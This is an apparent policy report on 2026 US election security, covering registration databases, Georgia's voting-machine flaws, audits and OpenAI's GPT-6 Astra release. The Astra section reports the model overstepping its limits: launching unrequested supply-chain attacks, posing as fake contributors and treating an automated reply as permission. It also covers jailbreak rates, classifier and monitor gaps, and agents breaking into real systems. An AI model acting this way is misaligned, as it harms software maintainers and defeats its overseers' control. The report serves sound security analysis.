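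Copying records is quick once the attacker has access to the database. A model could work out an unfamiliar set of tables faster than a person could, but the Illinois attackers copied records without one. Changing records to affect an election is much harder. The attacker needs write access and has to choose changes that will matter on election day but go unnoticed until then. A model could pick out voters by address or party in minutes, but knowing when a county loads its pollbooks, or how its staff would react to a sudden batch of address changes, takes local knowledge that may not be written down anywhere.

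A model can't shorten the time an intruder has to stay hidden. An intruder who alters records in September must go unnoticed until November, while some voters discover errors in their details as they request mail ballots or vote early. Waiting until the last weekend reduces that time, but the changes may then come too late to reach the pollbooks. The Illinois attackers went unnoticed while they worked slowly and gave themselves away when they sped up, a mistake that a careful person could have avoided without a model.

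Attackers also find it harder to hide when election offices share information. After the FBI circulated the internet addresses used against Illinois, states and federal analysts found that networks in another 20 states had connected with at least one of them. Not every warning reached the people who needed it, and in one state the technical staff received a warning that nobody passed on within the government. According to NASS, the national association of secretaries of state, CISA and the FBI gave officials a similar warning about Iranian hackers in 2020. The federal government has since reportedly stopped funding the center through which election offices shared such information, so officials may take longer to recognize that the same attacker is trying many counties.

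### CISA's count of 20 states

CISA published its plan for the midterms on 24 September 2026, a date several state officials called too late. The 13-page document is titled *2026 Election Infrastructure Security Plan: Securing the Next 250*, according to Tulsa Today's *Election Infrastructure Security Plan* (2026). Citing the plan, Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers have tried to breach the voter registration databases of all 50 states, and that over the last decade they have had confirmed success in at least 20.

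The magazine does not define an attempt or a success. In the Senate committee's report, the belief that Russian hackers had targeted all 50 states was based largely on scanning, which one federal official compared to someone walking down a street to see who is home. If CISA also counts scanning as an attempt, the figure of 50 is weak evidence that hackers tried to break into every state's systems.

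The figure of 20 is more surprising. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Targeting of Election Infrastructure During the 2016 Election* (2018) refers to successful penetration of a registration database "in a small number of cases", and the committee's later report describes breaches of election systems in two states, including Illinois. Unless many cases are missing from those reports, the other 18 must come from later breaches, other attackers or a broader definition of success, which might count a stolen county password as well as full control of a state server.

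A White House fact sheet from July 2026 suggests one possible explanation. *Intelligence chiefs back Trump's claim China interfered in US elections* (Ozimek, 2026) reports the fact sheet's claim that China and its proxies "bought, stole, or hacked" data on as many as 220 million Americans. President Trump said the records came from 18 states. Two and 18 make 20, which may be a coincidence. But if CISA counted those states, some of the successes in its count might involve data that someone bought, or copied from a campaign or a data broker, without a break-in at a state office.

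Whatever CISA counted, the figure does not mean that attackers altered the voter rolls in 20 states, because an attacker can get into a database without changing it, as in Illinois. The Brennan Center's *Voter Registration Database Protections Are Resilient* (2026) finds no evidence that anyone corrupted a state's registration system in any past election. It also cites a joint report from the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which concluded in 2021 that no foreign actor had tampered with registration data in the 2020 election.

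In the plan, CISA recommends that everyone who uses the database or a connected system sign in with a second proof of identity besides a password. For accounts with special privileges, it recommends methods that resist phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to trick people into handing over their credentials. An ordinary six-digit code does not resist phishing well, because a fake website can collect the code along with the password, whereas a hardware key works only with the genuine site. CISA also advises continuous monitoring for unusual activity and logs complete enough for officials to find and reverse unauthorized changes.

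Two-factor authentication would not have stopped the Illinois attackers, because they never had to sign in. Monitoring might have caught them before 12 July if it had flagged database commands on a page where voters enter their names. Staff used the logs to date the intrusion and work out which records the attackers had seen. Someone would have had to test the public website to find and fix the flaw beforehand. CISA offers website scans for free, and West Virginia's secretary of state says in the Los Angeles Times' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new U.S. cyber plan comes too late* (2026) that his office has continued to receive website reviews. Minnesota, by contrast, expected to spend about $250,000 on private testers.

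States report that they already do much of what CISA recommends. The Brennan Center cites a survey by the Center for Election Innovation & Research, a nonprofit, in which all states use a second proof of identity, audit their systems and keep backups, and most store a copy offline. The *2024 Voter Registration Database Security Report* (2025), which presents the survey, describes strong practices in "respondent states". State offices reported on their own practices, and their answers are weak evidence of how secure the county computers that connect to their databases are.

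### Stolen records, altered records and sites offline

An attacker could use a registration system to harm an election in several ways, which require very different levels of access.

| Outcome | Access the attacker needs | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen records used in an influence campaign | Permission to read the database, or a copy held elsewhere | Very little, since nobody can take the data back |
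| Altered records that send voters to provisional ballots | Permission to change records, before pollbooks load them | Logs, backups and provisional ballots |
| An office or results site knocked offline | None | Local voter lists, paper ballots and the official canvass |

John Cohen, a former Homeland Security official now at the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, is most worried about stolen data. In CBN News' *Security Expert* (2026), he describes a hacker who takes information from a registration system and uses it in an influence campaign. Much of the information such a campaign would need is already public or for sale, according to the White House fact sheet, so an attacker who only wants to tailor messages to voters doesn't need to break in. But private details, such as license numbers, would prove that a breach had happened and make a false claim of altered rolls more believable.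 The Brennan Center also warns that someone could leak news of a successful breach. Officials would then have to confirm the theft while explaining that the rolls hadn't been altered, perhaps before they had finished checking.

Altered records harm voters more directly. In a hypothetical county where 50,000 people vote in person at 20 polling places, an attacker who changed the addresses of 2 percent of those voters would force about 1,000 people to use provisional ballots, or 50 at each polling place. If each ballot took an extra ten minutes, that would add more than eight hours of work at each location. Most of the 1,000 votes would probably count, but the longer lines would delay other voters too.

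The damage would be hard to spread across the country. *What Trump's newly declassified documents do – and don't – say about threats to US elections* (Cohen and Liptak, 2026) describes a January 2020 intelligence report which concluded that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea could access and potentially manipulate registration data and pollbooks. It also predicted that any breaches would be local, because states and counties run their own systems. Early voting also gives officials a chance to find the changes and restore a backup. The Brennan Center notes that Arizona requires polling places to have a printed roster or another backup in case electronic pollbooks fail. But a roster printed after the data was altered would contain the same wrong addresses, so officials need a copy made earlier.

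An attacker can knock a website offline without breaking in, by flooding it with traffic. The FBI and CISA told voters before the 2024 election that such attacks were not a concern for election integrity, MeriTalk reports. That is true of the vote count but less true of a polling place whose pollbooks need a live connection. A stronger AI model adds little to this kind of attack, which depends mainly on how many computers the attacker can direct at the target.

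Breaking into a results site would be worse than flooding it with traffic. In 2016 Russian hackers repeatedly tried SQL injection against one state, and officials there said the election results website was among the targets. The Senate committee noted that a successful attack could have let the hackers change the unofficial totals shown on the site. State officials thought they would have caught any discrepancy quickly, but people would already have seen the false totals.

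### Stolen passwords or stronger models

Better AI models arguably add little to the danger to these databases, because attackers already have easier methods. Check Point, a security company that sells protection against phishing, found that phishing was the most persistent threat to the 2026 elections and that hackers would probably prefer cheap operations they could repeat on a large scale, according to MeriTalk (2026). Its other evidence is weaker. It includes the roughly 1,300 web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" that people registered in January, according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026), but many of those must belong to campaigns and civic groups.

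CISA's tests support the argument better. Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a CISA report on state and local networks, released in July 2026. In several cases the agency's testers took full control of a network "within hours or days", and CISA concluded that many of its partners could not stop "even moderately skilled adversaries". The findings come mostly from the Biden years, before models like Mythos Preview existed. An attacker who can already take over a county network within days gains little from a model that speeds up the attack.

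However, this argument depends on the attacker having the skills of CISA's professional testers. Even "moderately skilled" people are limited in number, and most of them have legal jobs. When a model can carry out the steps between a stolen password and control of a small office network, the attacker no longer needs to know how to do them. Stolen passwords then become more dangerous because more people can use them. AISI's results support this, since they show models completing those steps on a simulated network. John Cohen says that unsophisticated attackers have already used AI to develop sophisticated attack plans, but his remark is weak evidence about hacking because he gives no details and goes on to talk about physical threats.

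Governments would also gain something from using AI models. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to get through its simulated office network. At that rate, attacking 100 counties would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A government could hire more people, but it would have to train them and keep the operation secret. Running several copies of a model at once would remove much of this staffing limit.

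More attackers do not necessarily mean more successful attacks. In an October 2018 assessment quoted by the Senate committee, Homeland Security found that many actors regularly targeted election systems with common tactics but had only limited success. That August, someone tried SQL injection seven times on Vermont's online registration site and failed each time. Inexperienced people with a capable model might fail just as often against a well-defended state database.

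The view that models widen the set of capable attackers seems more convincing, mainly for county offices and for theft. A newcomer who wants to cause doubt about an election can steal records from whichever county is easiest to break into. Altering a particular state's rolls in time for election day still requires access, local knowledge and weeks without detection, and the governments most likely to have all three were dangerous before the new models arrived.

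## Voting machines with known flaws: Georgia and the delayed federal report

Voting machines are harder to reach than registration databases, but their flaws can go unrepaired for years. Georgia is the best-documented example. The state requires all in-person voters to use one touchscreen model, the ImageCast X, which it bought in 2019 from Dominion Voting Systems, now called Liberty Vote. The ImageCast X is a ballot-marking device, which prints paper ballots for a separate scanner to count. Researchers reported serious flaws in the device to the state in July 2021. Corrected software has been available since March 2023, but Georgia had not installed it by the 2026 midterms.

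### What the researchers found

In 2020 a federal court allowed voters who were suing Georgia over its election technology to have one of the touchscreens tested. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks testing it. They found weaknesses in nearly every part of the device that an attacker could reach (Halderman, 2023). The worst involved the files that define the ballot on each touchscreen. County staff prepare these files on a central computer, called the election management system, and carry them to the touchscreens on USB sticks. Someone who controlled the central computer could use the files to put malicious software on every touchscreen in the county.

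Georgia's printed ballot shows the voter's choices as text and as a QR code, but the scanner counts only the QR code. Malicious software could change the code and leave the text alone. Voters would not see the change, but a hand count of the text could reveal it. The software could also change both, leaving no correct record on the paper. Then only the voter could notice the error, before the ballot goes into the scanner.

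Most voters don't check their printed ballots closely enough to notice a changed vote. Halderman's group ran a mock election on devices it had secretly altered to change one vote on every printout, and only about 6 percent of voters reported an error. University of Georgia researchers watched real voters in November 2020 and found that 51 percent barely glanced at their ballots, even when poll workers prompted them to check.

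Suppose a candidate in Georgia leads by 21,000 votes, which is half a percent of 4.2 million ballots, roughly the number cast in November 2026. Switching just over 10,500 ballots would reverse the result. If 6 percent of the affected voters complained, officials would receive about 630 complaints across 159 counties, or about four per county. They would have no good way to tell whether a touchscreen had been hacked or a voter had pressed the wrong name.

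### The dispute over access

Halderman and Springall had direct access to a touchscreen and to the passwords and cards that poll workers use. An attacker in a real election would need physical access to the touchscreens or a way into the central computer, which most states keep disconnected from outside networks. Dominion hired MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, to judge whether the attacks were practical. MITRE's *Independent Review of BMD Security Analysis Report* (2023) says that security researchers with unrestricted access could probably compromise any manufacturer's device. MITRE had no Georgia equipment to test, so it accepted that the attacks worked as the researchers claimed and assessed whether anyone could carry them out during an election. According to Halderman, MITRE called the attacks "operationally infeasible" on the assumption that officials strictly control access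 to the hardware and software.

That assumption had already failed after the 2020 election, when officials in at least one Georgia county let in computer technicians working for allies of Donald Trump, and the technicians copied the election software. Halderman says unauthorized people then distributed it widely. In PBS's *Inside Georgia's effort to secure voting machines as experts raise concerns*, Gabriel Sterling, a senior official in the Georgia secretary of state's office, argues that the procedures around the machines deal with almost all of the flaws, since poll workers would notice a voter tampering with one. This argument is reasonable for voters, but it doesn't cover officials who give outsiders access to the equipment.

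MITRE was probably right that an outsider acting alone would struggle, but it was wrong to assume that officials could rule out help from an insider. The copied software also matters more now than in 2021, because an attacker could use a current AI model to search it for new flaws without touching a county's equipment or leaving anything in its logs. The attacker would still need a way to get malicious files onto the county's central computer, which a better model doesn't provide.

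CISA confirmed the researchers' findings in June 2022 and published an advisory listing nine flaws. CBS News reported that the agency said officials should mitigate them "as soon as possible" but that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting them in an election. Dominion then wrote a new version of its software, Democracy Suite 5.17. Halderman could not confirm that it fixed the flaws because he did not have access to it.

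### A $20 subscription and public records

The update also dealt with a different flaw, in Dominion's ballot scanners, that Halderman and his students disclosed in October 2022. A scanner saves an electronic record of the choices on each ballot, called a cast-vote record. Dominion's scanners shuffle these records to protect ballot secrecy, but the shuffle was so weak that an outsider could put the records back in the order the ballots were cast. Anyone who also knew the order in which people voted could then start matching names to votes.

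Max Springer, a Princeton researcher who studies AI and had no background in security, tried this on Georgia's primary of May 2026. He paid $20 for access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes a program, runs it and corrects it until it works. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Springer, 2026) describes how he gave the agent the published research and asked whether the method would work in Georgia. He then supplied public lists of early voters and the cast-vote records, which anyone could request. Within a few hours, the agent had produced a working analysis and told him which other records it would need to identify individual voters, without ever refusing or raising a concern.

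The agent recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots in 114 of the 139 counties that Springer examined, or 98.9 percent of the in-person ballots in those 114 counties. The order alone doesn't identify voters, but with the early-voting lists, about 1 percent of early in-person voters could be matched to a single ballot, because each was the only person of their party to vote in their precinct on a given day with a certain type of ballot. Springer then obtained scanner logs and check-in records for Heard County and a busy site in Cherokee County. In Heard County, the agent matched most of the 650 early in-person voters to a specific ballot and narrowed each of the rest to two possible ballots. He reports the same result for 1,860 early voters at the Cherokee County site.

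The matches in those two places are less certain than the 1 percent, because people don't always scan their ballots in the order they check in. If one voter checks in and leaves without voting, every later match could be off by one. A reader raised this objection under Springer's article, adding that Springer could not test his matches without exposing real voters. Sterling says in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades* (2026) that the matching still involves a fair amount of guessing. Both are right about the weakness, but an employer doesn't need perfect matches to intimidate workers, because a worker who believes the boss can look up a vote is already under pressure.

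Springer's analysis exposed a weakness in ballot secrecy but did not change the vote totals. He worked from copies of public records and never connected to a voting machine. A separate check of the same primary supports the totals. According to *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026), the company Enhanced Voting examined images of all 2,081,900 ballots and confirmed the winners of all 1,785 contests.

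The flaw had been public for more than three years, so it was not a zero-day either, and the corrected software had been certified for three. Springer estimates that a trained programmer would once have needed weeks or months to turn the research into working code on the right data. His estimate may be high, but it is clear enough that people with less training can now do the work. Withholding Claude Mythos Preview could not have prevented this, because an ordinary subscription was sufficient. The work would also have been hard to block with safeguards on the agent, because reproducing published research with public data is normal academic work.

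In July, the Georgia secretary of state's office responded by telling counties to remove some of the information that Springer had used. CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say* reports that the office now handles requests for the sensitive records, blacks out parts of them and is working with a vendor to scramble the order properly before release. This should help if nobody inside an election office leaks the originals. Marilyn Marks, who leads the Coalition for Good Governance, an election transparency group, argues that the state should instead stop recording the order. In a comment on Springer's article, David Jefferson suggests doing this by storing the ballots sorted by their contents, which would leave no trace of the voting order.

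### Five years without the repair

The dates that Halderman gives, extended to election day, show where the time went.

| Stage | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| The court keeps the report from the manufacturer | July to December 2021 | 5 months |
| Dominion prepares new software | December 2021 to October 2022 | 10 months |
| Federal testing and certification | October 2022 to March 2023 | 5 months |
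| Georgia continues with the old version | March 2023 to November 2026 | 44 months |

Certification applies to one exact version of a voting system, which a laboratory must test before it is approved. A manufacturer that changes the software needs approval for the new version, even when the change only fixes a security flaw. Certifying a whole new system can take much longer. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission adopted version 2.0 of its voting system guidelines in 2021, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the first systems certified to them. Certification doesn't guarantee security. Federally accredited laboratories had tested the ImageCast X repeatedly, and the commission said that none of the flaws Halderman reported violated its requirements.

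CISA recommends aligning the rules for certification and security updates so that officials can install fixes without losing certification. Navarro (2026), in *Election Security Gaps Exposed in Newly Released Reports*, wants Congress to go further, so that officials can repair a flaw found in October before the month ends. Navarro is an adviser to President Trump and writes as an advocate, but the proposal addresses a real obstacle. It would have saved Georgia at most five months of the delay, more than two-thirds of which came after federal certification.

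In 2023 the state decided it could not update the system before the 2024 presidential election, though it approved tests in several counties. Officials estimated it would cost $15 million for technicians to visit tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners. Another plan, which would also have removed the QR codes, would have cost $66 million. The legislature funded neither plan. By September 2026 the manufacturer had offered the software for free, but the secretary of state's office said it was still at least $30 million short of the cost of the work, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia election board urges voting software update over privacy*.

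Georgia also has its own approval step. In August 2026 a member of the State Election Board proposed a rule that would have forced an update before the midterms. A lawyer for the secretary of state replied that the state had not certified the new version and installing it would take months. Counties were already building the ballots for November. The board rejected the rule, then voted 3–2 on 28 September for a resolution urging the update anyway. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *State Election Board pressures secretary of state to update voting machines* (2026) quotes a county election director who had already said that an update before the midterms was not "feasible at all".

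By then, the officials who refused to change the software were probably right. CBS News' *Georgia voting flaw raises ballot secrecy concerns weeks before midterm elections* reports that Ben Adida, an election security expert, told the board that a software change days before a major election could cause bigger problems than it solved. But officials could make the same argument before any election, and the state had let three quieter years pass without making the change. Giving a manufacturer early access to a powerful AI model might help it find flaws sooner, but it would not have shortened the state's delay.

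### The unpublished federal studies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote a report describing significant vulnerabilities in the country's voting machines, but federal officials disagreed over whether to publish it. In June 2026, Reuters' *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near* reported that White House officials had held the report back for months. According to Reuters' three unnamed sources, it describes outdated software and machines that can connect to the internet. It recommends measures such as software updates and does not claim that anyone has changed votes.

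Some White House officials argued that publishing the report could reduce voters' confidence, particularly among Republicans. Others objected that it did too little to support Trump's false claim that the 2020 election was rigged. But ODNI officials and their advisers had wanted repairs to begin in late 2025 so that states could finish before the midterms.

The worry about confidence is reasonable. In their own report, quoted in WABE's *Critics blast Georgia's plan to delay software updates on its voting machines*, Halderman and Springall predicted that partisans would use the mere existence of flaws to discourage voting and cast doubt on results. But secrecy offered little protection, because earlier administrations already knew about some of the weaknesses, and capable attackers presumably did too. Once Reuters revealed that the federal report existed, voters had a reason for suspicion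 but no details to judge it by. Publication would have been most useful in late 2025, when states might still have acted, though Georgia's experience suggests that many would not have finished in time even then.

ODNI had also commissioned a study from Mojave Research, a small cybersecurity firm, which spent about six weeks examining Dominion equipment that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 elections. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* describes at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in commercial software on the system, five of which Mojave exploited. All 12 were already known and had fixes, some available well before the election. The firm also found disabled firewalls, reused passwords and active cellular modems, which gave access to software that officials had thought was isolated. It found no evidence that anyone had used these weaknesses or changed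 votes, though it wanted another six months to a year to look.

Mojave expected to grow its team from about 10 people to 60 and examine more systems before the midterms, but it received a stop-work order in October 2025. Its chief executive, Jason Wareham, believes the government ended the work partly because the firm had not found evidence of a stolen election. He says he was told that Kurt Olsen, a Trump adviser who had promoted claims of fraud in 2020, led the effort to stop the work, but he has no direct proof. ODNI says the work ended because Mojave had completed its analysis. That is hard to reconcile with Mojave's claim that it had authorization to proceed and money for new equipment, although the claim comes from a firm that lost a contract.

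Mojave says that the manufacturer, Liberty Vote, told Mojave's researchers it planned no changes before November, while Liberty Vote says it has never received the report. In August 2026, Wareham was still pressing for the report to be published.

In July the White House released a large set of declassified documents about elections, but it is unclear whether the delayed ODNI report was among them. The White House's *Election Integrity* page describes voting machines as "extremely exposed to attack". The documents were more measured. The Pulse of NH's *Declassified documents touted by Trump* quotes a January 2020 intelligence assessment that judged that attacks on vote-counting systems could delay results and create uncertainty but would probably not affect "the integrity of certified results". Just Security notes that the release mixed raw intelligence with finished analysis, so the documents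 don't all deserve the same weight.

### Checking the machines against the paper

The assessment's confidence in certified results makes sense where officials have paper ballots and check them, as in a risk-limiting audit. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. If the machine count gave the wrong winner, an audit with a 10 percent limit has at least a 90 percent chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result.

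The most efficient version is a ballot-comparison audit. Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each one with the scanner's record of that same ballot. The number they need to check depends on the diluted margin, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by all the ballots cast, including those that left the contest blank. Mark Lindeman, now policy director at the election technology group Verified Voting, and the statistician Philip Stark worked out a rule for a 10 percent risk limit. If officials find no discrepancies, they can stop after checking a number of ballots equal to about 4.8 divided by the diluted margin. For a diluted margin of 2 percent, they would check 4.8 / 0.02 = 240 ballots.

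If the reported winner leads by 2 votes per 100 ballots but did not really win, errors must have added at least 2 votes per 100 ballots to the lead. One misread ballot can add at most 2, by taking a vote from one candidate and giving it to the other, so at least 1 ballot in 100 must differ from its record. The chance that 240 random draws all miss such ballots is at most 0.99 to the 240th power, or about 9 percent.

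On this reasoning alone, 230 ballots would be enough. Lindeman and Stark add a safety factor of about 4 percent so that one serious discrepancy doesn't automatically force a full hand count. The number in their rule is therefore 2 × 1.039 × 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10), or about 4.8.

The number of ballots an audit must check depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. A sample of 240 ballots is enough for a county or a large state, but a margin of 0.1 percent would require about 4,800. Texas carried out its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, on a US Senate race that the Democrat James Talarico won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). That is a diluted margin of about 12 percent, so a ballot-comparison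 audit could have stopped after about 40 ballots if it found no discrepancies.

This method only works if officials can match each electronic record to its paper ballot. Springer used these records, so a system that makes them easy to audit needs stronger protections for secrecy. Where officials can't match single ballots, they can count whole batches by hand, which takes far more work. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia ran a record 20 risk-limiting audits after the midterms. Focal News, a small local site, reports in *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) that workers counted more than a million ballots by hand.

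Georgia also uses software to read the printed text in the scanners' images of every ballot. In the May primary, this check caught a mistake in Candler County. A scanner's ballot file omitted a disqualified candidate who was still listed in a touchscreen's file, so the scanner misread 12 ballots and counted some "Yes" votes on a local tax as "No". No hacker was involved, but the error resembled the attack that changes only the barcode, since the count was wrong even though the printed text was right. The mistake also illustrates Adida's warning about hurried changes to machines that have to work together.

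The image check for the November midterms found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). Only 14 were on ballots printed by touchscreens, and none of the 204 affected an outcome. This is good evidence against widespread tampering with the barcodes, but it is weaker than a hand count of the paper because the images come from the scanners, and malicious software on a scanner could in principle alter them.

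### What an audit can't repair

An audit can't recover a choice that the paper never recorded. If malicious software changes both the text and the barcode, the ballot, its image and the count all agree on the wrong vote. The Georgia audits therefore can't rule out the more serious of Halderman's two scenarios, although nobody has found any sign of it. An audit also can't restore a ballot's secrecy, or give a vote back to someone who left a long line after a scanner broke down on election day. It works only if there are paper ballots and officials have kept them safe. In 2023, according to Halderman, Louisiana was still using the ImageCast X without paper for early voting.

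Only 17 states and territories use risk-limiting audits, whether or not the law requires them to. Texas passed laws in 2021 that require the audits and allowed five years to prepare. The National Academies recommended in 2018 that every state have them within a decade.

To counter altered printouts, Halderman mainly recommends that most voters mark their ballots by hand and that touchscreens be kept for people who need them. Georgia law will require the QR code to be removed from January 2027. An attacker could then no longer change only the part of the ballot that voters can't read, but voters would still have to notice a change in the text. Princeton CITP's *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure* calls the removal a step in the right direction but says that requiring touchscreens for everyone is bad policy with or without the code. A state committee has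 until 31 January 2027 to recommend what Georgia should buy for 2028.

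## GPT-6 Astra: a release 61 days before the midterms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 16 days before states had to send ballots to military and overseas voters. In April, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the company had no reliable way to stop misuse. OpenAI's model was probably more capable, but OpenAI released it to the public and relied on safeguards to stop most users from using its hacking capabilities.

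### From warning to release

On 7 August, 88 days before the election, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. The term comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

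- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way of attacking a hardened target and carry out the whole attack.

A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the usual ways to break in. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below.

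OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised that government agencies and outside safety groups would test the model. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the stronger safeguards to the early findings on Astra and to the July attack in which other OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

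On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level. Part of the evidence came from tests in which the company's experts gave Astra a goal, some source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The version tested turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

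The security firm Irregular also tested the model on 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. One of the flaws Astra found let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". The difference matters little for a county office, since CISA's testers had taken over some state and local networks within hours or days without a model like this.

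OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. The Critical label is therefore not a judgment about elections. An attack on water or power could disrupt voting, but the theft of a voter list would do far less damage than the three catastrophes.

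OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay to work on safeguards and does not mention the midterms.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved it because it had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for later models. The dates in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the public in mid-November, about two weeks after the vote. The decision meant that election officials did not have to deal with a new Astra model in the last weeks of the campaign, but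 nothing suggests that this was OpenAI's reason for it.

### What the public could use

The public could use Astra through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API, but the standard version refused most requests to build an attack. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue, an access level that requires an application and extra account security.

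The standard version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent. Defenders use these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can use them to break in. On simulated attacks that test an organization's defenses, the standard version completed 7.4 percent and Daybreak Blue completed 76.9 percent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a wider set of advanced hacking requests.

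Someone who wanted to attack an election office with the public version would therefore have needed a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten prompts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that refuses one trick will often refuse similar ones.

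A successful prompt also has to get past classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content and can block an answer. Four private firms tested the model with its safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and says it has since countered them. It accepts that some broadly reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

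An attacker might also avoid asking for anything forbidden. OpenAI acknowledges that a user can spread harmless-looking steps across several conversations and accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### The attack that nobody requested

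UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders without being asked. The institute set the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. In some runs, Astra picked a piece of open-source software outside the challenge and wrote malicious code for it. It then posed as invented contributors, sending in harmless improvements to win the maintainers' trust and arguing against accurate security reviews.

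Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

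The rate depended heavily on the instructions. In an earlier round of testing, described in the system card, AISI found unauthorized attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

AISI got the 29.2 percent result with the cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behavior, so the result does not estimate how often the released product attacks strangers. Other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so its success in fooling a simulated reviewer is weak evidence that it could fool a real one. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, which may have changed its behavior.

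However, AISI's simulation weakens OpenAI's claim that Astra is its most aligned model to date, meaning the most likely to stay within the limits people set. OpenAI had based one of its own tests on the Hugging Face attack, giving models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Yet in AISI's simulation, Astra overstepped its limits far more often than Sol. OpenAI may have corrected the failure it knew about without correcting a closely related one. Six days after the release, it added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

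The released product therefore depended on its safeguards to stop harmful behavior that training had not prevented. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Because the monitor runs at the same time as the model, a harmful action can happen before the monitor reacts. For some requests made through the programming interface, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the task.

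Systems like this have attacked real targets. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organizations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. If an agent broke into a state's election website in October, officials would have to treat it as an attack, even if nobody had intended one.

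### Eleven runs against a hardened network

In another test, AISI told Astra to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute had built with three separate sections, software that detects malicious programs, and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. The model began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the research section.

Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. With only 11 completed runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 72 percent (95 percent confidence interval). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

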